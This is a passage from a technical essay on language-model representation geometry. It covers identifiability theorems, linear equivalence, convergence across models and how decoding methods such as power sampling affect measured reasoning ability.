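The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more general problem decades earlier. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us almost nothing to know about that world except how many things it contains.

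Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds in one exactly when the corresponding relation holds in the other. For example, if four people each know exactly two of the others, we can draw them as four dots joined in a ring. The dots and the people have the same structure, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing each other.

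Any four things form a ring under some relation, because we can simply list the pairs that count as neighbours. Excluding made-up relations of this kind doesn't help much, because genuine but trivial relations can also form the ring. Newman gives the example of things whose names come from different alphabets. If we know only which things a relation holds between, we also have no basis for calling it important. Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation that we know about independently.

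This objection mostly does not apply to Singh's claim, because Singh specifies the relation as an inner product. The vectors determine its value, so we can't choose it ourselves. For example, the inner product of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is always 4. The model also uses the inner product to score the next token.

Looser claims, such as that a model's vectors contain a map of the world, are more vulnerable. Suppose we have the hidden vectors for 1,000 towns in a space with 7,168 dimensions. Unless the vectors line up in a special way, some linear transformation and shift will put every town in its correct place on a map of Europe. Another will fit them just as perfectly to a map with the towns shuffled at random. A perfect fit to these towns is therefore no evidence that the model represents geography. There would be evidence if the same transformation and shift also put towns that were not used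 to fit them in roughly the right places.

Newman describes a similar inference in explaining Russell's view. Someone treats a few small areas of a large white screen, and parts of a red pattern appear. If the parts fit a simple scheme, such as a set of concentric circles, and the treated areas are a random sample, the person can reasonably infer that the pattern continues across the untreated areas. The inference is reasonable because the scheme is simple and covers more than the areas already seen.

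### A claim that could turn out false

This suggests a better version of Singh's claim, which is that the labelled arrangement has regularities much simpler than the arrangement itself, and that these regularities predict what the model does with new texts. This claim isn't true of every possible model. If a model assigned a random vector to each context, its labelled arrangement would still determine everything the model wrote, but there would be no shorter way to describe the arrangement and no way to predict the vector for an untested context.

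As an example of such a regularity, suppose the three toy tokens now stand for "yes", "maybe" and "no". The model reads that a door is open and then has to answer whether it is. Its final vector is (2, 1), so "yes" has a probability of 0.727. Suppose also that the vector reverses each time we add "it is not true that" to the front of the statement. One negation gives (−2, −1), where "no" has a probability of 0.98, and two give (2, 1) again. This rule fits in one sentence and covers an unlimited number of texts. Someone who had tested it with up to three negations could predict the result for five and then check whether the model's output matched.

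But a rule based only on the text is just as short, namely that the model answers "yes" after an even number of negations and "no" after an odd number. The geometric rule is worth having only if it predicts something more. Suppose a more tentative statement produces the shorter vector (1, 0.5), which gives "yes" a probability of 0.59. Unlike the text rule, the geometric rule then predicts that one negation reverses this vector and gives "no" a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the firmer statement.

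A rule fitted to some contexts would be good evidence for the claim if it also predicted behaviour in others, preferably with different topics or lengths. It should beat equally simple rules about the text. It should also beat rules fitted to shuffled labels, a comparison that would show how much of the fit comes from the method's flexibility. Finally, it should make its predictions without running the network on the full new text, since otherwise they could rely on the network's own computation of the behaviour.

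Singh's experiments with averaged vectors come close to this kind of test, because averaging is a simple rule about how vectors combine. The lower scores mean the rule holds only partly at best. Singh treats the best averaging method for each model as a stand-in for one a machine might learn. But if every model needs its own method, the rule is less simple than it first appears.

The similar steps that Zhou and colleagues found in arguments with the same logical form are a more promising candidate. If researchers could use the steps of an argument on one topic to predict where an argument on another topic leads, and what the model then writes, they would have the sort of regularity the claim requires. Similarity among steps they have already measured doesn't show that they can make such predictions.

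Singh's paper offers another candidate explanation, the "associative organization" of the space. Tokens that often occur together should have large inner products and point in similar directions, and contexts should lie near the tokens that tend to follow them. The claim about contexts adds little, because training a model to predict the next token means training it to put contexts near the right tokens. The claim about tokens is more informative, since we could count how often words occur together and predict the angles between their vectors before looking at the model. Singh supports it with similarity maps like the one from the grading task, but doesn't test predictions of this kind. Even if such predictions succeeded, they would explain only a small part of what a model can do, because these counts can't distinguish a correct statement from a false one that uses the same words.

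## Whether the same behaviour requires the same geometry

If an ability is a geometric property of a model's vectors, every model with the ability should have that property. We can therefore look for geometry shared by models that behave alike. The ability could depend on different properties in different models, but then none of those properties would explain what the models have in common.

### Stretching the space without changing the output

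Suppose we double the first entry of every hidden vector in the toy model and halve the second. We also halve the first entry of every token vector and double the second.

| | Original model | Stretched model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector d | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Token vectors A, B, C | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0), (0, 2), (−0.5, −2) |
| Logits of A, B, C | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Angle between A and C | 135° | 104° |
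| Angle between B and C | 135° | 166° |
| Angle between d and A | 27° | 7° |

The logits stay the same because each factor of 2 cancels a factor of ½. For C, the sum is 4×(−0.5) + 0.5×(−2) = −3, as before. The logits match in every context, so the two models produce the same texts with the same probabilities under any decoding procedure, although most of their angles and distances differ.

Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances can rate two models that disagree as more alike than two that agree about everything. The correlation was 1 for the two models that disagreed about the capitals of France and Italy. If we stretch the first of those models, it still agrees with the original about everything, but the distances between its three points change from 1.41, 3.61 and 3.61 to 2.06, 6.08 and 4.27, and the correlation with the original is about 0.89.

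We can also change a real model's geometry without changing its behaviour. If we double one of the learned scales in the last normalisation (and its offset) and halve the matching entry of every token vector, the model's outputs stay the same. If the model uses the same table for its input embeddings, we would also have to adjust the earlier layers to compensate.

If we multiply the hidden vectors by any invertible matrix M and the token vectors by the transpose of M's inverse, the inner products between hidden vectors and token vectors stay the same. Two models related in this way are called linearly equivalent.

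Some geometric properties survive every such map. If a flat boundary separates two groups of hidden vectors, a flat boundary still separates them afterwards. A plane remains a plane, the number of dimensions stays the same, parallel lines remain parallel, and midpoints remain midpoints. Lengths, angles and distances generally change, and a circle can become an ellipse. A point's nearest neighbour can also change. The point (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1.5), but the stretch moves these two points to (2, 0) and (0, 0.75), which makes the second closer.

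### What identical probabilities fix

If a model uses its whole space, only a linear map can change its final layer without changing its output probabilities. Roeder and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates it for two models that have the same vocabulary and number of dimensions and give every token the same probability in every context. If one of the models satisfies a "diversity condition", a single invertible matrix turns the final hidden vectors of one model into those of the other, and its inverse transpose does the same for the differences between token vectors. The theorem concerns differences because adding the same vector to every token vector changes all the logits in a given context by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

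The diversity condition requires D linearly independent differences between hidden vectors and D between token vectors, so neither set of vectors can lie in a flat slice of the space.

We can see why the theorem holds by recovering d from the toy model's probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits, which is 5 for A and C and 4 for B and C. Each difference is also the inner product of d with a difference between token vectors. Since A − C = (2, 1) and B − C = (1, 2), this gives two equations for the two entries of d:

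2d₁ + d₂ = 5

d₁ + 2d₂ = 4

The only solution is (2, 1). The stretched model has the same probabilities but different token vectors, so its equations have the same right-hand sides but different coefficients, and their solution is (4, 0.5). In a new context, the right-hand sides change identically in both models and the coefficients stay fixed. The same matrix therefore converts one model's solution into the other's in every context. With D dimensions, the argument needs D independent equations, which the diversity condition provides.

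The theorem fails without the diversity condition. Suppose we add a third entry to every hidden vector and set the third entry of every token vector to zero. The hidden vectors' third entry could then contain anything, such as the length of the text, without affecting the probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has far more tokens than dimensions. A large vocabulary makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it.

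### An attempt to single out one geometry

If many geometries produce the same behaviour, we might still have a reason to prefer one. Park and colleagues proposed such a choice in 2024, called the causal inner product. The aim is to make concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to, correspond to perpendicular directions. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, the method adjusts for the covariance of the token vectors, a matrix Σ that records how widely they spread in each direction across the vocabulary:

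⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

This means "whitening" the token vectors (rescaling the space until they spread equally in all directions) and then using the ordinary inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change as one matrix for the token vectors and its inverse transpose for the hidden vectors, so it has the same form as our stretch and does not change the output.

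In the toy model, Σ⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and every pair of tokens is 120 degrees apart. Every pair is also 120 degrees apart in the stretched model, so the new angles, unlike the old ones, are the same in linearly equivalent models. But any three tokens in a plane would be 120 degrees apart unless they lay on one line, so the angles here carry no information about the words. The angles can be informative in a real model, which has far more tokens than dimensions.

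The evidence that this geometry is the natural one is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) tried to break token vectors into interpretable features and found nothing coherent without whitening. But *Concepts Whisper* (2026), which tested mapping representations between languages in 17 models and four language pairs, found that directions derived from the causal inner product did not measurably outperform random directions with the same distribution of variance. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different inner product, based on hidden vectors instead of token vectors.

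The choice of Σ is also somewhat arbitrary, since it gives rare and common tokens equal weight. Weighting tokens by frequency would give another geometry on which linearly equivalent models agree. Agreement between equivalent models is a good requirement for a geometry, but many geometries meet it.

### Properties that all equivalent models share

Another approach is to keep only the properties on which equivalent models can't differ. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) begin *All or None* with the observation that many language models have the same linear patterns. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, certain properties of this kind hold either in all the models with a given set of next-token probabilities or in none of them.

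Their result also covers models with different numbers of dimensions. It compares only the parts of the vectors that affect the inner products, which excludes components like the unused third entry above. If both models satisfy the diversity condition and have equally many dimensions, the result reduces to ordinary linear equivalence. Otherwise, the unused components can distort patterns, so a parallelogram in one model's full hidden vectors need not be one in the other's, even though the models give identical probabilities.

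One of their examples is closer to an ability. Suppose a model would answer "yes" or "no" if we added the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text in a collection. In some models, a flat boundary separates the hidden vectors of the "yes" texts from those of the "no" texts even before we add the question. If one model has such a boundary, then under the theorem's conditions an equivalent model must have one too.

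This rules out the explanation that the common patterns are accidents of how a particular model encodes its probabilities. It doesn't explain why the first model has the pattern, and it requires identical probabilities, which two separately trained models practically never have.

### When the probabilities are only nearly the same

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have geometries that are far from equivalent even when their probabilities are nearly identical by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and averages it using the first model's probabilities as weights. Tokens to which the first model gives very low probability therefore hardly affect the average.

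The construction builds a second model by rearranging clusters of hidden vectors. Each hidden vector points most nearly towards the vector of its top token, and hidden vectors with the same top token form a cluster. We permute the token vectors and move each cluster along with its token. The angle between a hidden vector and its top token's vector stays the same, but each cluster can have different neighbours.

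Four tokens in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. In the first model, P, Q, R and S point east, north, west and south, and the hidden vector for each correct answer has length 1 and points in the same direction as that token. In the second model, Q and R swap places, and so do their hidden vectors. No linear map turns the first set of hidden vectors into the second. The vectors for P and R add up to zero in the first model, and any linear map would keep their sum at zero. In the second model they are at right angles, so their sum is not zero.

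If the token vectors have length 3, both models give the right answer a probability of 0.907, and the KL divergence is about 0.13 (using natural logarithms). At length 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is about 0.0005. The hidden vectors are the same at both lengths. The models still differ in which wrong answer they make least likely, but all the wrong answers are now so improbable that this difference adds very little to the divergence.

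In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other, stayed at or below 0.001. The result matters because developers train language models by minimising a loss closely related to this divergence. On data with one correct label per input, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different geometry.

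Trained models show a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and restricted the final vectors to two dimensions. In one training run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities typically differed by a factor of about three. The experiment shows that equally good models can differ in geometry, but leaves open whether trained models with nearly identical probabilities do. The result may also depend on the restriction to two dimensions, which forces the ten clusters into a ring where each has only two neighbours.

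Other measures of closeness do guarantee similar geometry. The first that Nielsen and colleagues give compares the logarithms of the probabilities without weighting them by probability, so unlikely tokens count fully. After some rescaling, the distance is the largest of several standard deviations of the differences across inputs and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, then the representations differ by at most 2Dε on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1 (the worst score), where D is their number of dimensions. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 0.25 in two dimensions and below about 0.00007 in the 7,168 dimensions of Kimi K3.

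*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the root mean square distance between the two models' logits. In the example with four tokens, this distance grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as the KL divergence falls, so it detects the rearrangement. The paper also shows that a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance if no token's probability falls below some minimum. But the guarantee is very weak for a large vocabulary. With 160,000 tokens, the squared logit distance could be at least 90 million times the divergence.

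They then trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model. On synthetic data with seven categories, every student was 99.9% accurate. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students trained to match its logits. On images of birds, the teacher's vectors also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier did little better than chance at recovering these from the KL-trained students' vectors, although the students named the birds as well as the teacher did. The students clearly matched the teacher's ability at one task with a different geometry. Whether KL divergence itself caused the difference is less clear, because on both datasets the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL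 divergence. Some of the gap may come from how well each kind of training worked.

Larger networks may have less of this problem. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 neurons to classify points on a plane, using 20 sets of random starting weights for each width. Between runs, wider networks learned probabilities that were closer by the stricter measure and representations that were more similar. The theorem doesn't require this, so it is presumably a tendency of training. A task with two-dimensional inputs can't show whether it continues up to the size of a language model.

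*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two small language models, both Pythia models with 160 million parameters, trained separately on the same data. The best linear map from one model's vectors to the other's left an average error of 13% of the width of the whole cloud of vectors. Allowing only rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale gave 15%. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match excellent, but the same error was under 4% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. The two language models' geometries are related, but even the best linear map leaves a good deal unexplained.

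### Two networks that draw the same skull

If two networks are small enough, we can compare their behaviour on every possible input and then look at every neuron. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour. We can also display a neuron's activity at every pixel as a picture.

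Kumar and colleagues' main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking favourites from a set of 15. A neural network produced each image. The program mutated these networks, which started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

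The neurons differ between the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to recognisable features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face become symmetric only in the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another.

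The two networks also respond differently to changes in a single weight. In the bred network, such a change might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in their paper to show both networks at their best, and published all the others. Other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

One objection is that the trained network might contain the same orderly features in a rotated form, which looking at individual neurons would miss. Linear equivalence makes this a serious possibility. Kumar and colleagues reply that rotation is unlikely to account for fine-grained patterns that look nothing like a skull. The contrast also remained when they looked along the main directions of variation in each layer and when they changed the weights in random directions, and neither method depends on singling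 out neurons.

The comparison shows that networks can behave identically on every input and still have very different hidden layers. This doesn't conflict with the linear identifiability theorem, which concerns only the last vectors before the output. It is much less certain how far the result applies to language models. Each network learned a single image, and people picked the few bred networks they liked from an enormous number that mostly produced shapeless blobs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many faces might be more likely to represent symmetry once and reuse it.

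Some indirect evidence comes from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different procedures for the two. GPT-4 got both right, which it could have done with either one general procedure or several separate ones.

Whether the two skull networks have the same abilities depends on what counts as an ability. They do if we count only what a network does with its present weights, as Singh does for a language model. If we also count what a network could easily learn next, the bred network probably has more abilities, since small changes to it produce other plausible skulls.

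### Evidence that models converge

The opposing view is that large models end up with similar geometry whatever their design. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. The most striking support comes from comparing language models with vision models. Researchers give captions to a language model and the matching pictures to a vision model, then check whether captions that are close together in the language model belong to pictures that are close together in the vision model. The match tended to be closer for more capable models.

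Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this increase was an artefact. With many dimensions and few samples, even unrelated sets of vectors score above zero on common measures of similarity, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeating the whole analysis many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures, and counting only similarity above the level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded.

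Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For a standard measure that compares the whole table of similarities between samples, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on each sample's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed, at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which samples are near each other, and found no sign that they also converge on the distances.

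*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and also ignores exact distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that ignores exact distances but covers the whole set of points. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the points in each model (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both measures, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

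You et al. take this to mean that convergence is global as well as local. But the spanning tree is less independent of the local evidence than it seems, because it always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A score can also be above chance and still be low, since unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours.

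You et al. then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's contribution to about 0.39, the models kept 39% of their local score and 35% of their global one. At a setting ten times stricter, they kept less than 6% of each, and the advantage of larger models also weakened. These figures suggest that the lengths typically differ by roughly 10 to 20%. You et al. describe this as much weaker convergence. It could also be read as rough agreement, although distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

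Models can behave the same way without this kind of convergence, because a linear map can change which points are neighbours without changing any output probabilities. If separately trained models have similar neighbourhoods, the cause must be their data and training. The finding is also only limited evidence that the shared geometry carries an ability. A vision model can't write captions, yet it shares some of its neighbourhoods with models that can. The shared structure may help both kinds of model with their tasks, but it isn't enough for either task.

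### What a shared ability requires

Two models can share an ability even if their output probabilities are very different. For example, both might name capitals correctly but differ in style, confidence and everything else they write. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply to such models, so we have to ask what the ability itself requires of their vectors.

Suppose the models answer yes-or-no questions by greedy decoding, and their answer is always the single token "yes" or "no". To answer correctly, a model's final vector d must have a positive inner product with the difference between the token vectors ("yes" minus "no") when the answer is "yes", and a negative one when it is "no". In every model that answers reliably, a flat boundary therefore separates the final vectors for questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". All these models share this linear separability,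 and every invertible linear map preserves it. But it hardly explains the behaviour, because the boundary is just where the output changes from "yes" to "no".

The separation of English texts from texts in other languages before anyone asks about the language is a better candidate, because the readout at that point has to predict the next word, which doesn't automatically impose a boundary between the languages. Other candidates are a step that is parallel across pairs of words and a small subspace that contains most of the variation relevant to a task. None of these depends on the choice among linearly equivalent descriptions, whereas particular angles and distances do unless we specify them relative to something else in the model, as the causal inner product does with the token vectors.

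All this concerns the final layer. Earlier layers can differ more freely, because later layers can undo the differences, as in the toy example where the last layer reversed its input. The differences don't have to be linear.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, provided that the later layers barely distort distances. If two such models have identical outputs, their earlier vectors must be nearly the same up to rotation, reflection and a shift. The vectors can differ by at most an amount proportional to √(2L + L²), where L is the largest fraction by which the later layers stretch or compress small distances. The square root is zero when there is no distortion but reaches 0.46 when L is only 10%, and the bound multiplies it by two further constants. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test in practice, though some common training methods push networks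 towards it. Whether two language models share the geometry of their middle layers must therefore still be measured case by case, and a pattern found in both may play no part in producing either model's output.

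## Why the decoding procedure matters

Singh's conclusion holds given a fixed decoding procedure. That condition matters because, with the same weights and vectors, one procedure can find the right answer to a question most of the time while another never does. So if an ability is something a model does reliably, the arrangement of its vectors alone doesn't determine which abilities it has.

### Greedy choice, temperature and top-p

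In the toy model, the final vector (2, 1) gives the tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and −3. Greedy decoding always picks A. Temperature divides every logit by the same number before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 turns the logits into 4, 2 and −6. Doubling the hidden vector would have the same effect. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability until their probabilities add up to at least p, then drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, it keeps A and B and drops C, because A's probability is below 0.9 but the combined probability of A and B is above it.

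| Decoding rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.049 |
| Ordinary sampling (temperature 1) | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | under 0.001 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These rules never reverse the probability ranking of two tokens. They differ only in how strongly they favour the most probable ones, but the effect accumulates over a long text. Suppose that writing C ruins a solution and that these probabilities apply at each of 200 steps. C then appears at least once in about 63% of texts under ordinary sampling, and in under 1% at a temperature of 0.5. But if B is the token that leads to the solution, greedy decoding never chooses it.

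### Sharpening whole texts

Low temperature sharpens each choice of token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead. The probability p(x) of a text x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Power sampling aims to produce each text with the probability

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and larger values of α shift probability towards texts that were already likely.

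Karan and Du explain the difference with a model that writes two letters, each either "a" or "b". With their numbers slightly adjusted, the model starts with "a" 45% of the time and then always writes "b". It starts with "b" 55% of the time and then writes either letter with equal probability.

| Text | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
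| ab | 0% | 40% | 45% | 57% |
| ba or bb | 100% | 60% | 55% | 43% |

Suppose ab is the right answer. Greedy decoding starts with b, the likelier first letter, so it never succeeds. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first letters, giving 0.2025 for a and 0.3025 for b, so the chance of sampling a is 40%. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete texts, giving 0.2025 for ab and about 0.0756 each for ba and bb, so the chance of sampling ab is 57%. More sharpening widens the gap. At a temperature of 0.25 the success rate falls to 31%, while power sampling with α = 4 raises it to 78%.

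The same vectors produce all these success rates. Power sampling helps here only because the right answer is the most probable text. If the right answer were "ba", ordinary sampling would produce it 27.5% of the time and power sampling with α = 2 only 21%.

No one can compute the sum in the formula for a real model, because there are far too many texts. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

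1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program computes r = [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)], where q is the probability that rewriting would produce that version. It keeps the new version with probability r, or always if r is at least 1, and otherwise returns to the old one.
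4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model moves on to the next block.

The factor q corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others when it rewrites. In the two-letter example, suppose the current text is ba, and the model rewrites it from the start by ordinary sampling and gets ab. With α = 2, r is (0.45² × 0.275) / (0.275² × 0.45), or about 1.64, so the program always accepts the change. For a change from ab to ba, r is 0.61, so the program accepts it 61% of the time. After enough rounds, the text is ab with a probability of 57%, which matches the formula. Karan and Du estimate that, for answers of average length on a mathematics benchmark, the model has to write 8.84 times as many tokens as usual.

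### How well power sampling works

Karan and Du compared power sampling, with α = 4, to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They trained on competition mathematics with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm. The benchmarks were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

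| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
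| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of RL on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the RL training hadn't covered. It also scored higher than RL for all three models on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

The table is weaker evidence for power sampling than it appears. Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained. Power sampling's 60-point lead over RL on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini mostly reflects a poor RL run, since training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. The two Qwen models also have identical starting scores on two benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

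Several 2026 papers made the method faster. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) proved that power sampling is the same as low-temperature sampling with a correction for each candidate token. The correction is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the two-letter example with α = 2, it is 1² = 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Multiplying the squared first-letter probabilities by these corrections gives 0.2025 and about 0.151, so a's share is again 57%. Ji and colleagues estimate the correction by having the model write eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates.

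On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time for a MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes and slightly raised the score, to 75.8%. It also raised the HumanEval score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 39.2% to 79.3%. But a much simpler method, generating 16 answers and choosing the most common one, scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was better than power sampling and slightly better than RL. On a model already trained with RL, power sampling added only 1 to 3 points.

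The sampler in *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate texts in parallel. It is up to 17.6 times as fast as the Metropolis–Hastings version and at least as accurate. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) restart the rewriting near positions where the model is uncertain about the next token. Their method was up to 12.6 times as fast. It was the most accurate training-free method, or tied for most accurate, in five of nine comparisons, though they picked the best of four settings each time.

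Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of Power-SMC, 64 candidates were statistically equivalent to about eight after 64 tokens, and the final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. A cruder procedure that regularly keeps and copies the most probable candidates scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

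Talwar and colleagues then trained models to follow the power distribution much more closely. This gave the best results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (78.4% on MATH500, against 75.4% at low temperature). It did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 for Phi-3.5-mini, and it made the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapse into very short answers. The probability of a short text is a product of fewer probabilities, so the power distribution favours short texts. The earlier samplers apparently avoid this problem because they follow the power distribution less closely.

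Power sampling can also make a majority vote worse, so the best decoder for a single answer may not be the best one for a vote. Suppose two lines of reasoning with probability 0.2 each lead to the right answer, one with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong answer, and 30 others with probability 0.01 each lead to different wrong answers. The right answer wins a vote by 40% to 30%. With α = 2, its probability rises to 46%, but the main wrong answer now has 52% and wins. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that power sampling lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

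On harder problems, the gains may disappear. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the original power sampler on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. With power sampling, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and 16.7% for greedy decoding. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding. RL raised both scores to about 23%. Power sampling increased the share of answers that ended without a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have contributed to the lack of improvement.

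### An earlier decoder that brought out reasoning

Researchers had already found that the usual decoding rules could hide an ability. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) worked with models that, unlike many current ones, hadn't learned to write out their reasoning by default. One question was about the price of 16 glasses, where each costs $5 but every second one costs only 60% of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 immediately answered $60. When it had to begin with one of its less likely first tokens, it calculated the price step by step and correctly got $64.

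Chain-of-thought decoding starts from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continues greedily. It then chooses the answer with the highest confidence, measured by the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens at each position in the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the largest PaLM 2 model's score from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version of that model with additional training on instructions and worked solutions scored 67.8%. The smaller Mistral-7B scored 25.1% with chain-of-thought decoding, compared with 9.9% for greedy decoding, 7.5% for sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and 6.4% for top-p sampling.

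On the first 100 GSM8K problems, choosing the most probable of the ten texts scored 37%, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing by confidence in the answer. The reasoning that led to the right answer was often not the most probable text, and power sampling would not be expected to help in those cases.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

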